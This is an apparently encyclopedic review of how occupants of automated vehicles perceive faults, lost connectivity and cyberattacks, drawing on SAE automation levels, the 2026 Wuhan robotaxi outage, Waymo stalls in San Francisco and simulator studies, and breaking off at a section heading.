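# Whether people in automated vehicles notice faults and cyberattacks, and how to alert them

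## Who is in the vehicle and what can go wrong

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. The term covers both a family car that keeps its lane on a motorway while its owner watches and a driverless taxi whose passengers sit in the back and cannot reach a steering wheel. These vehicles can go wrong in ways that older cars could not. A sensor or computer may fail, the radio link to the operator may drop, or an intruder may get into the software. Some of these problems are obvious to the people inside. Others do not affect how the ride feels, and whether anyone on board learns of them depends largely on what the vehicle shows and what the people are doing at the time.

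How much it matters that people learn of a fault or cyberattack depends on what they have to do in the vehicle. The usual scale for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), and the levels are easiest to understand by what each leaves for the human to do.

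At Levels 0 and 1 a person drives, with sustained help on at most one of steering and speed. At Level 2 the system handles both but can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the person in the driver's seat is a supervising driver, who has to watch all the time and correct it. The system need not warn of a problem, as the safety engineer Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*; the human is supposed to spot it and step in. At Level 3 an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away but must stay fit to drive and take over when asked. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over, so every occupant is a passenger, even one sitting behind a steering wheel. A Level 4 system works only in certain places or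 conditions, while a Level 5 system can go wherever a typically skilled driver could.

These roles depend on which feature is engaged, so in a single trip one person may be a driver in town, a passenger on the motorway under a Level 4 feature, and a driver again at the exit. The level also reflects the manufacturer's intention, and according to SAE International, no test can establish it from outside. Koopman adds that an advanced Level 2 car may be practically indistinguishable from a robotaxi, except that its maker holds a human responsible for safety. An occupant therefore cannot tell from a smooth, competent ride whether they are supposed to be catching the car's mistakes.

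SAE International gives the example of a car with a faulty brake caliper that pulls to the left whenever it brakes in slow traffic, and describes the response at two levels of automation. At Level 2, the supervising driver sees the car leaving its lane, then steers it back or switches the automation off. At Level 4, the automated driving system detects and corrects the deviation without the passenger's involvement, then continues in a reduced mode until it can stop safely.

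The user's role is harder to define at Level 3. A fallback-ready user must respond to a request from the vehicle and also to any "evident" failure, even if no request comes. The standard's example of an evident failure is a burst front tyre, which pulls the car so strongly to one side that somebody reading a book would feel it. SAE International does not expect the user to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. A slight pull under braking falls between these two cases. If the system detects the pull and cannot cope with it, it issues a request. If it does not detect the pull, the car depends on the user to notice it, even though the user is allowed to look at something else. SAE International does not specify how strong a pull must be to count as evident.

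Passengers have no duty in any of these cases, but they may still have good reason to want to know about a problem, because they can fasten a seat belt, ask the vehicle to stop, call the operator, or decide not to get out into moving traffic.

### What the driving system does and what it needs a connection for

A driving system repeats a loop many times a second. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It locates the vehicle, usually by comparing sensor data and satellite positioning with a stored map. It predicts where other road users will go, plans a path, and controls the steering, motor and brakes to follow it. An error early in the loop carries through to the end. If the software places the car half a metre to the right of where it really is, the path will be off by the same amount, and the drift may feel just like a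 steering fault to the people inside.

All of this normally runs on board. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues note in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that autonomous vehicles do not strictly need to communicate with other vehicles or road infrastructure to carry out their basic functions. Outside connections add to the information a car gathers itself. In *Supporting Situational Awareness in VANET Attack Scenarios*, Almani, Furnell and Muller describe vehicular ad hoc networks (VANETs), the wireless networks that cars form with one another and with roadside units. Vehicles use these networks to exchange warnings of congestion, accidents and closed roads, and roadside units can help a car determine its position. A robotaxi also uses mobile data to receive trips and map updates, report its condition, and let passengers talk to support staff.

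The same data link carries remote assistance, which is help from staff at a distance. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant supplies information or advice, but the automated driving system still does all the driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes in real time.

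When the link drops, the vehicle can usually still sense, plan, steer, brake and stop. It loses the advice, fresh map data and warnings from beyond the range of its own sensors, and the passenger can no longer hear the operator. The ride may feel unchanged for many minutes, until the vehicle needs help and stands waiting, as robotaxis have done in real outages. But a remotely driven car loses its driver when it loses the signal, and a car designed to rely on roadside data loses one of its inputs. SAE International prefers to call such a dependent system cooperative rather than autonomous.

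### Impaired systems, silent failures and safe stops

An impaired, or degraded, system still runs but has lost part of its sensing, computing, connection or integrity. SAE International uses a narrower term, system failure, for a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A robotaxi with good sensors and no data link is impaired but has not failed in that sense. System failure also excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature, such as losing track of a faded lane line. A design limit and a malfunction can look the same to the driver.

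Connectivity failure is the loss or delay of the link between the vehicle and its operator, its maps, other vehicles or roadside equipment. An intrusion is unauthorised access to the vehicle's systems or data, or manipulation of them, and it need not affect the driving. *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles* (Linkov, Zámečník et al., 2019) separates active attacks, which interrupt or replace the car's messages, from passive attacks, which only gather information, such as where the car is and when its owner uses it. An occupant has nothing to notice in a passive attack of that sort. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite et al., 2026) uses "passive attack" differently, for an unauthorised change of route during a simulated robotaxi ride, which a passenger who knows the way might well notice.

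For the person in the seat, a more useful distinction is whether anything draws attention to the fault. A failure is announced if a message, sound or vibration makes it explicit, and silent otherwise. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) staged one of each in a driving simulator. In the silent failure, the turn signals did not appear on the car's displays while it overtook. In the announced failure, which the paper calls explicit, a ransom demand filled the touchscreen.

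The two cases show why neither word should be taken to mean more than its definition. The ransom demand came from the supposed attacker, so an announcement does not prove that the vehicle has detected anything. The automated driving continued as before, so an alarming announcement does not prove that there is danger on the road. A burst tyre with no warning counts as silent, but everyone in the car would notice it. The difficult cases are faults that produce neither a warning nor a strong sensation. Often there is no warning because the vehicle has not detected the fault, and then even a very well designed alert will not sound.

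When a Level 3 system detects that it cannot continue, it issues a takeover request, the signal that a person must resume driving (SAE International calls this a "request to intervene"). In SAE International's example, a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. The system issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way. If the user never responds, some vehicles will brake to a controlled stop in their path. A Level 4 car may also prompt a passenger in the driver's seat to drive, for instance as the motorway ends, but this is not strictly a takeover request, because the car can handle the situation safely even if the passenger is asleep.

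When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 2 the supervising driver is responsible for this, and at Level 3 the fallback-ready user generally is. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do it alone, if necessary on backup power or a spare computer. The risk is minimal only relative to the circumstances, so the vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, or in a live lane. A passenger who feels the car stop in a live lane may not know whether it has reached its minimal risk condition or broken down.

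### Noticing, diagnosing, responding

Noticing a fault means seeing, hearing or feeling that something is wrong. Diagnosing it means knowing what it is, and responding means doing something useful about it. The distinction matters because people can manage one step and not the next. Somebody may see the car drifting, for example, and wait for the automation to correct it. A study that counted only takeovers would miss anyone who noticed a problem but left the automation on. In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) exposed 20 participants to unexpected attacks in a simulated Level 2 car, and set out to study both their situation awareness and their responses.

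People can also respond to a problem without knowing its cause. A supervising driver who feels the car drift can steer it back whether the cause was a crosswind, worn lane markings or a cyberattack. This is harder for a passenger with no steering wheel, who can only stay put, press a stop button, call for help or, once the car has stopped, get out. The right choice often depends on what has happened, so the vehicle has to either tell a passenger more about the cause than a driver would need or tell them plainly what to do.

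Researchers call the knowledge behind these steps situation awareness, a concept borrowed from aviation. In the standard account, which human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995, it has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant things around you, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what will happen next. In the drifting car, a driver perceives that the lane line is closer than it was, comprehends that the car is moving sideways and the automation is not correcting it, and projects that the car will be in the next lane in two seconds. Noticing requires at least some perception, and diagnosing requires comprehension. Endsley treated decisions and actions as separate from awareness, so a person can have an accurate picture of events and still do the wrong thing or do nothing.

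Almani and colleagues apply the same three levels to occupants whose cars receive false messages from other vehicles. They want users to stay aware enough to check a suspicious traffic warning with a roadside unit before the car acts on it. An untrained person could not do this without an interface designed for it, and at Level 4 it would give a safety task to occupants who by definition have none. Staying aware would also be hard, because long, uneventful rides reduce awareness even in people whose job is to watch.

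### Why evidence about drivers transfers only in part

Most of what researchers know about reactions to vehicle attacks concerns drivers at Levels 2 and 3, and they know much less about Level 4, as *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (2025) points out. In that paper, the Level 4 occupant is still a driver who may need to intervene, unlike a passenger in the back of a robotaxi.

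A person in the driver's seat can see the road ahead, the mirrors and the instruments, and can feel the wheel if a hand is on it, while a rear passenger may see only a headrest, a side window and a screen. The driver can also use the pedals and has some experience of how this car, or one like it, normally brakes and corners. Expectations also differ. Payre and colleagues told their participants that they were ultimately responsible for driving if the system failed, whereas a robotaxi customer has paid not to have that responsibility and may assume that an odd manoeuvre is normal for these cars.

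Some findings from drivers should also apply to passengers, since people can feel a hard jolt from any seat and an absorbing task takes their eyes off the surroundings whatever their role. Takeover times and the quality of steering afterwards don't apply to a car without controls. Results from drivers probably overstate how well passengers would notice faults that show mainly on the road ahead.

Some studies have put people in the passenger's position, but they do not close this gap. Alam and colleagues put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi. All held a driving licence, 46 were 40 or younger, and none was over 60. People who have never learned to drive, or have had to give it up, are among those with the most to gain from robotaxis, and they may interpret the vehicle's behaviour quite differently from these participants.

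Research came to these questions late, because early work on vehicle security was mostly about the machine. Parkinson, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *Cyber Threats Facing Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, sorted a large literature by vulnerability and countermeasure, and found it mostly reactive, with many gaps. Two years later, Linkov and colleagues judged research on how people behave toward autonomous driving "nearly absent". Two open issues were how people behave during an attack and how a car could tell an inexperienced driver that an attack was under way and what to do about it. Linkov and colleagues also cited an analysis which found that many texts by security experts use rhetoric that makes the threat look larger. Almani and colleagues then asked directly whether users will be aware of an attack, and found relatively few studies that had tried to answer this. Experiments have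 followed, several of them in simulators, but in 2026 Alam and colleagues still found little empirical work on how attacks affect people during an autonomous taxi ride.

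## Listing what each fault or attack lets people perceive

Security engineers usually list what can go wrong with a vehicle by component. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by the European Union's member states, identifies 107 risks and discusses the most serious ones system by system, under headings such as sensing, vehicle control, connectivity and cloud systems. This order suits the people who secure the parts, but it is less useful for working out what a passenger will notice, because faults in different parts can feel the same from the seat. For example, a car may stand still in traffic because it has lost its radio link, a sensor or its battery charge.

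The designer needs a table with one row per failure, written from the occupant's point of view. For each failure, the designer records what changes in the car's motion, its route, the screens, the cabin sounds and the phone app, writing "nothing" where there is no change. Another column lists what a person must already know to recognize the change as wrong, since a wrong turn looks wrong only to someone who knows the way. The last column gives the time from the start of the failure to the first cue.

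The entries below follow from how automated vehicles work. They describe the most that people could notice, and many people will miss cues that are present.

| Failure | What changes for the people inside | What they must know to see it as wrong | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost remote link | Often nothing at first. Later, a stop that does not end, calls that do not connect, an app stuck on its last status | How long an ordinary wait lasts, and that calls normally connect | At once if the car stops whenever it loses the link; otherwise when it next needs help, which may be never |
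| Wrong position | The car runs too close to a lane line or turns late; the map marker sits on the wrong street | Where the car should be in its lane, or which street this is | Seconds for a sideways error; at the next junction for an error along the road |
| Wrong destination | An unexpected turn, a new arrival time, a different address on the screen or app | The way, or the address as first entered | At the first wrong turn for a local; on arrival for a stranger |
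| Undetected pedestrian | The car does not slow down; the display shows empty road where somebody is standing | That the person is there, and where the car would normally start to brake | One or two seconds before it is too late |
| Frozen display | The picture stops changing while the view outside moves on | That the picture should move | Seconds, for someone who looks while the car is moving; not at all at a red light |
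| Ransom message | A demand for money covers the screen; the driving may not change | Nothing, to see that it is odd; a great deal, to judge whether the threat is real | At once for anyone facing the screen |
| False speed reading | The number does not fit the passing scenery or the surrounding traffic | Roughly what that speed looks and feels like | Seconds for a gross error; perhaps never for a small one |
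| Turn signals that stay off | No arrow on the display and no ticking as the car changes lane | That this manoeuvre calls for a signal | Only during each turn or lane change |
| Data theft | Nothing | No knowledge helps | Never during the ride |

Some of these entries depend on how a particular car works, so the rows need filling in again for each design. The speed row, for example, covers only the case where the displayed number alone is wrong. If the driving software uses the same false figure, the car will also travel too fast or too slowly, which gives people a second cue. People inside the car cannot tell from a missing turn-signal arrow whether the exterior lamps are dark as well.

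The timing column is more useful when the designer compares it with the time available to act. In the case of the undetected pedestrian, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 13.9 metres per second. Stopping from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. The car therefore has to start braking about 32 metres away if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², or about 12 metres away if it brakes as hard as a dry road allows, at roughly 8 m/s². The first sign of trouble is that the car has not begun to slow at 32 metres, and after 12 metres it can no longer stop in time. The car covers the 20 metres between these points in under a second and a half, and an occupant would have to notice, decide and brake within that time. A passenger in the back has no pedal, so this cue can only frighten them.

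When filling in the knowledge column, designers tend to overestimate what passengers know. An engineer knows that a lane change comes with a ticking sound and that the figures on the display should match the people on the pavement. Someone who has never driven may know neither, and so can perceive every symptom in the turn-signal row without having any reason to think something is wrong.

### Harmless events that look like failures

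The table leaves out normal behavior that looks like a failure, which is common in robotaxis. Two years before the outage in Wuhan, Fortune (2024) reported that people there were already calling the local robotaxis "silly radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name. The cars moved slowly and did not always respond to events on the road as a human driver would. Regular passengers learn to tolerate hesitation, which is also the main symptom of several failures in the table.

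A fault or attack can look identical to normal operation for a while. To passengers, a car waiting for a remote assistant to approve driving past an empty bag looks exactly like one that has lost its connection to that assistant. A detour around roadworks begins with the same unexpected turn as a trip to the wrong address.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that out of 10,000 rides, 500 include a harmless stop that puzzles the passenger and one includes a stop caused by a real failure. A passenger who took every puzzling stop for a failure would be right once in 501 times, and would soon stop doing so. Now suppose that only one in a hundred of the harmless stops lasts longer than five minutes, while the failure always does. A passenger who becomes suspicious only after five minutes would then face five harmless stops and one real failure, and be right one time in six. The length of the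 stop is a far better cue than the stop itself, but the passenger must wait five minutes for it. That may be acceptable in a car park, but it is a long time in a live lane, and waiting is not an option in the case in the pedestrian row.

The designer can deal with this by adding the most common harmless events to the table as separate rows, then looking for any cue that distinguishes them from the failures they resemble. During a harmless detour, the address on the screen should stay the same while the arrival time gets a few minutes later. During a harmless cautious stop, a call to the operator should still connect. If there is no such cue, passengers cannot tell the two apart without help, however attentive they are.

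### When the screen depends on the faulty part

The address on the screen is a helpful cue only if it is correct. Many automated cars also show a picture of the road with nearby vehicles and people drawn in. Passengers can't use this picture to check the driving if it comes from the same software that steers the car, though they naturally treat it as a check. A pedestrian the software has missed will be missing from the picture too. If the software places the car on the wrong street, the marker moves smoothly along that street, so the display still agrees with the driving.

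It therefore helps to list the source of each cue in the table. What people see through the window and feel through the seat does not pass through the car's computers. A map on a passenger's own phone is also separate from the car, but it may rely on the same satellite signals and mobile network. The operator's app can show only what the operator's servers hold about the trip, and a car that has lost its link stops updating those servers, so the app is not an outside source even though it runs on the passenger's phone.

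Once the cues are listed, some faults look much harder to notice. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, people inside can notice only by looking out of the window, which rules out anyone who is reading or whose view ahead is blocked by a headrest. If the destination is wrong, a passenger who doesn't know the city and relies on the car's map may have no independent cue before the journey ends. A blank screen is in some ways better than a frozen one, because people can see that it has stopped working.

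### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

The largest robotaxi stoppage that passengers have described in any detail involved Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan, a city in central China, began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to Li and Woo's Reuters article *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police recorded no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

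Three passengers' accounts are detailed enough to examine channel by channel. Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a woman surnamed Zhou also came to a halt on an elevated road. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return to Wuhan, an unnamed passenger said the car felt jerky from the moment it set off, then turned a corner and would not move.

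In the motion column, the cue was strong and immediate, and anyone could tell without special knowledge that it was odd for a taxi to stop among moving lorries. The jerky start may have been an earlier symptom, or it may equally have been how that car always drove. The passenger might never have mentioned it if the ride had ended normally. The route column stays empty because the passenger said the car had been going the right way.

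Passengers received different information at different times. The unnamed passenger's screen showed a request to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a notice that the driving system was abnormal and staff would arrive in about five minutes. Zhou said her car kept alerting her to a problem and advised her not to open the door. She mentioned this before describing the stop, so the car may have given the warning while it was still moving. Lu got no explanation for about half an hour, until a recorded voice attributed the disruption to a "network issue". His app continued to show the trip as active.

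That app status is the stale cue described in the lost-link row, though nobody has explained publicly why it did not change. It was also slightly harmful. An app shows "Active" when a ride is going well, so a passenger who checked it would have had some reason to sit and wait.

Passengers in Wuhan could easily tell that something was wrong, but it was close to impossible to find out what. The unnamed passenger read on the screen that the driving system was at fault, then heard from a customer service agent that it was the network. The difference matters to passengers because a car with a network fault might drive off again as soon as the signal returns, while one with a broken driving system will not. People on an elevated road most needed to know whether the car was about to move and whether anybody was really coming, and even a correct diagnosis would not have included that. The screen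 had given a wait of five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

None of the messages that these passengers described mentioned that a hundred other cars had also stopped. With that information, every passenger would have known that the fault was not in their own car and that help would be slow. When City News Service contacted a customer service representative, the representative did not know of a widespread malfunction and asked for a vehicle number.

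### Where the Wuhan accounts conflict

The accounts differ most on the SOS button. In Wang's report, Lu's car moved off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. City News Service spoke to a man surnamed Lu on the same road, apparently the same person, who called the system useless and supplied a video of the car's rear screen repeatedly cutting off his calls. He reached a hotline by phone, waited nearly an hour for a specialist, and then called the police. They arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver and escorted him off the elevated road. Both accounts could be true if the button failed for a long time and then worked, but it is unclear what finally moved the car.

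*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal iFeng, describes a passenger, possibly Lu again, whose SOS calls the system cut off every time and who rang the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. The unnamed passenger, by contrast, pressed the SOS button after ten minutes and reached an agent within perhaps 15 seconds. The lines may have jammed as more cars stopped, so that early callers got through and later ones did not. If so, testing the button in a single car on a quiet day would not have revealed the problem.

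The better evidence is that the doors worked. The traffic police officer said that people could open them and that some hesitated because of the traffic. Lu could have got out but chose not to. The unnamed passenger pressed the door button and walked away. However, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a piece on a website that collects curiosities, reports that some people could not open their doors. One or two doors may have jammed, but a warning against opening the door, like the one in Zhou's car, could also easily have turned into a story about a locked door. A passenger who obeys such a warning never finds out whether the door would have opened.

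The unnamed passenger waited a little over ten minutes, Zhou an hour and a half, and Lu about two hours, though reports of Lu's wait differ. Wang writes that Lu's whole journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. City News Service reports that he had already been trapped for nearly two hours by 10:40 p.m., when the police had not yet arrived. Zhou boarded at around 8:30 and the car stopped about ten minutes later, so the first cars may have stopped a quarter of an hour before the police heard of it.

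### The cause, and the pause in permits

The police announced within hours that they were still investigating and that the likely cause was a "system failure", which rules out very little. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that when many cars stop together, a break in communication with the operator's back-end computers is more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said the cause could be either a cloud communication problem or a weakness in the software, and thought it had triggered a "safe stop" in each car.

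In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking a hundred days since the outage, stated as fact that the cars had lost their cloud connection, but named no source. It also gave a lower number of cars, about 80 to 100. A city transport official had promised in April to publish the findings, but in late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report. FintecDaily found Baidu still silent in September. A lost connection is still the most likely explanation because it fits both the simultaneous stops and the "network issue" message, but this is an inference.

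Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April, three government agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis or trials and told them to carry out safety reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new trials or enter new cities, though rival firms said their existing services were running normally. The authorities had frozen approvals once before, in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

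The review ended in late June, and permits then resumed gradually. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In October, Xpeng obtained a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint venture obtained one for Level 3 road tests in Hefei, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Baidu's own return has been slower. People in Wuhan saw its cars back on the road from early July, some with safety drivers, and in August passengers reported hailing them in three districts. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, reported that service had gradually resumed in some areas. But it quoted local officials as saying that Baidu was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial trials.

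Drafters finished a mandatory national standard in June and sent it for approval. The hundred-day article reports that it would require an automated driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance by itself. A car that meets the standard should no longer stop in a live lane when it loses its link, which is safer but makes the loss harder to perceive. Passengers in Wuhan knew within seconds that something had happened, but those in a car that keeps driving or pulls over smoothly may not find out until they try to call for help.

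### The San Francisco power cut and the Fourth of July

On Saturday 20 December 2025, three months before Wuhan, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, froze in the middle of rides. Videos showed the cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

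Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Waymo says the requests for confirmation came all at once and created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. The company then paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage, but Waymo does not say how many junctions they got stuck at.

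The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts suspected cars had lost contact with the remote staff altogether. Waymo's account does not mention this. Both explanations could be true, since some cars could have waited in a queue for advice while others had no connection to request it. In either case, the cars stood still because they had not received advice.

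A passenger could not have told, at least for the first few minutes, whether the car was pausing at a dark junction as it should, waiting its turn for an answer, or stopped with no mobile signal. People in San Francisco could see the dead traffic lights and jammed streets, and could reasonably suppose that their car was stuck like everybody else's. In Wuhan the other traffic was moving, so the stop looked wrong straight away. A visible outside cause can therefore hide a failure as well as explain a delay. The loss of mobile service would probably also have kept passengers from checking by phone, because their phones may well depend on the same masts as the car.

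Help was slow to reach the cars in San Francisco as well. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that police and other responders had to move stalled robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, says the power cut is probably the closest parallel to Wuhan.

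Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Dozens got caught in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of charge and needed towing, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Many electric cars display their remaining range, so low charge can be one of the few failures that people see coming, but only if the car shows the figure to passengers and they realise that a long jam reduces it. Otherwise, they notice much the same thing as when the car loses its link, which is that it stands still for no visible reason.

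At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks in the road that weekend, and one of them caught fire. A passenger filmed her car rolling over a firework at a junction, and somebody in the clip asks, "Are we on fire, dude?" The people in that car could not have missed the firework, but they had to guess whether it had set the car on fire in order to decide whether to stay in or get out.

### Attacks on record

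To explain these stoppages, the police in Wuhan cited a system failure and Waymo cited a backlog. Neither explanation involves an attack. But people inside would perceive the same cues whether an intruder, a lost link or a flat battery stopped the car, so a passenger who suspected hackers would have had no way to confirm or rule out an attack.

The NIS Cooperation Group states that research and recorded incidents "clearly show" that connected and automated vehicles can be hacked, with consequences that include full remote takeover and large leaks of sensitive data. Because this statement covers such vehicles in general and combines research with real events, it does not establish that anyone has attacked a robotaxi carrying paying passengers, and designers should not tell the public that it does.

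A lack of reports from passengers would also not prove that such attacks have not happened. A takeover that changed the steering or the brakes would probably come to light because passengers could feel the car move differently, but a leak of their journey data would give them nothing to notice. The assessment also warns that a hostile supplier could hide a change in a normal software update to avoid immediate detection, and people in the car might assume that any difference in its driving was a normal result of the update. Evidence of such leaks and hidden changes has to come from the vehicle's records and whoever holds them. Even for the Wuhan outage, which stopped about a hundred cars in public view, Baidu had not published the cause five months later.

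## Estimating what people notice without help

Occupants may notice far fewer cues to a fault or attack than they could. Several teams have staged faults or attacks in driving simulators without giving participants any helpful warning. Most put the participant in the driver's seat, and they variously measured how safe people felt, where they looked, and whether they took the wheel. Some of these measures are weak evidence of whether anyone noticed the problem.

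### Passengers in a simulated robotaxi

Alam and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real robotaxi ride. Each of their 50 participants took three rides of ten to twelve minutes through a virtual copy of Coventry, England. One ride was normal. In another, the car left its planned route without notifying the passenger. In the third, the tablet on the centre console froze, then displayed a message demanding payment to resume the trip. The researchers varied the order of the rides, triggered each event early or late so that people could not easily predict it, and gave participants a questionnaire after every ride.

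On a scale from 1 to 5, average perceived safety was 3.78 after the normal ride, 2.64 after the route change and 2.29 after the ransom message. Trust was 3.42, 2.79 and 2.62. Willingness to use such a service again was only 2.98 after the normal ride, and fell to 2.21 and 1.92 after the attacks. The ransom message made people feel significantly less safe than the route change did, but the two attacks did not differ significantly in their effect on trust.

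These scores reflect attitudes reported after the ride. Alam and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed the event, when they noticed it, or what they thought had happened. Someone who spotted the first wrong turn could have given the same scores as someone who grew uneasy only near the end. The tablet also had an SOS function, and its use could have served as a crude sign of alarm, but the paper does not report how many people used it.

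The safety scores allow a rough lower bound on how many people noticed the route change. Suppose that people who noticed nothing gave the same score as after the normal ride, and that everyone who noticed the change gave the lowest possible score, 1. The scores of those who noticed would then have dropped by 2.78 points on average. The average for the whole group dropped by 1.14 points, so about 41% of participants would have to have noticed. Few people who were merely puzzled by a detour would give the lowest score to everything, so the true share was probably higher.

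But these participants were unusually well placed to notice. All three rides followed the same five-mile route, so about two thirds of them had already ridden it when the change came. The researchers also recruited locally, and some participants must have known the real streets. A first-time visitor to a city has neither advantage.

The participants were also unlike typical passengers in other ways. The researchers selected people who had used ride-hailing services and knew the basic concepts of automated vehicles, and 80% held a master's or doctoral degree. The participants may have been quicker than most people to recognise odd behaviour, or more willing to tolerate it.

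The paper also reports inconsistent F values, which compare the differences between rides with the leftover variation in people's answers. A larger F is harder to attribute to chance. The text gives 31.74 for trust and 69.54 for privacy, but the table gives 60.53 and 31.74, respectively. The table must be wrong about privacy, because the averages and spreads reported for that measure cannot produce an F below about 38, however individuals answered. The error does not affect the conclusions, because all of these values are far larger than chance would explain.

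### A ransom demand and a missing turn signal

Payre and colleagues came closer to measuring what people notice, though they tested drivers. The 37 participants who finished the study sat at the wheel of a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway and did a word search puzzle with pen and paper. The missing turn signals and the ransom message occurred on separate rides, each while the car was overtaking. The message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data the driver typed in before the trip. Pressing a button marked "Pay after my trip" brought the map back. The car never asked the driver to take over.

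Nobody took over on the ride without a failure. Six of 32 drivers (19%) took over after the turn signals failed and nine of 33 (27%) after the ransom message, a difference small enough to be chance. These totals exclude drivers whose recordings the software lost. The difference was clearer in how many drivers went back to the puzzle, with 32 doing so after the silent turn-signal failure but only 24 after the ransom message.

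Takeovers overstated how noticeable the missing turn signals were. Drivers took over about two thirds as often for this fault as for a ransom demand, but only one of the six who did so reported having noticed that the signals were missing. *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), an eye-tracking analysis of the experiment, confirms that most drivers failed to notice the fault. By contrast, nearly half of the drivers looked at the ransom message for more than 12 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 330 metres at 61 miles per hour, the typical speed of the cars that stayed in automated mode.

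It is unclear why the other five took over. Six people took over, compared with none on the normal ride, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Payre and colleagues suggest that the car gave people too little information about its status during a manoeuvre that already felt risky. Some of the six may also have become wary after seeing the ransom message on an earlier ride. Whatever the reason, a designer who counted takeovers as detections would count five too many.

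Questionnaires can also miss an event. Payre and colleagues used a scale of situational trust, meaning trust in the car during a particular ride, and Alam and colleagues adapted their trust questions from the same scale. In Payre's experiment with drivers, the scores did not differ significantly between the three rides, even though one ride included a ransom demand with the driver's name on it. People can therefore notice something alarming without changing their answers about trust. The lower scores of Alam's passengers suggest that many noticed something, but the scores cannot be converted into a detection rate.

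One driver saw the ransom message, took over from a car that was driving normally, and crashed within seconds, so noticing the message did more harm than missing it would have. The others who took over after either failure avoided a crash, although they moved the steering wheel much more than the automation did. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take over the driving, but could make a similar mistake by getting out into traffic.

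### Drivers who were watching the road

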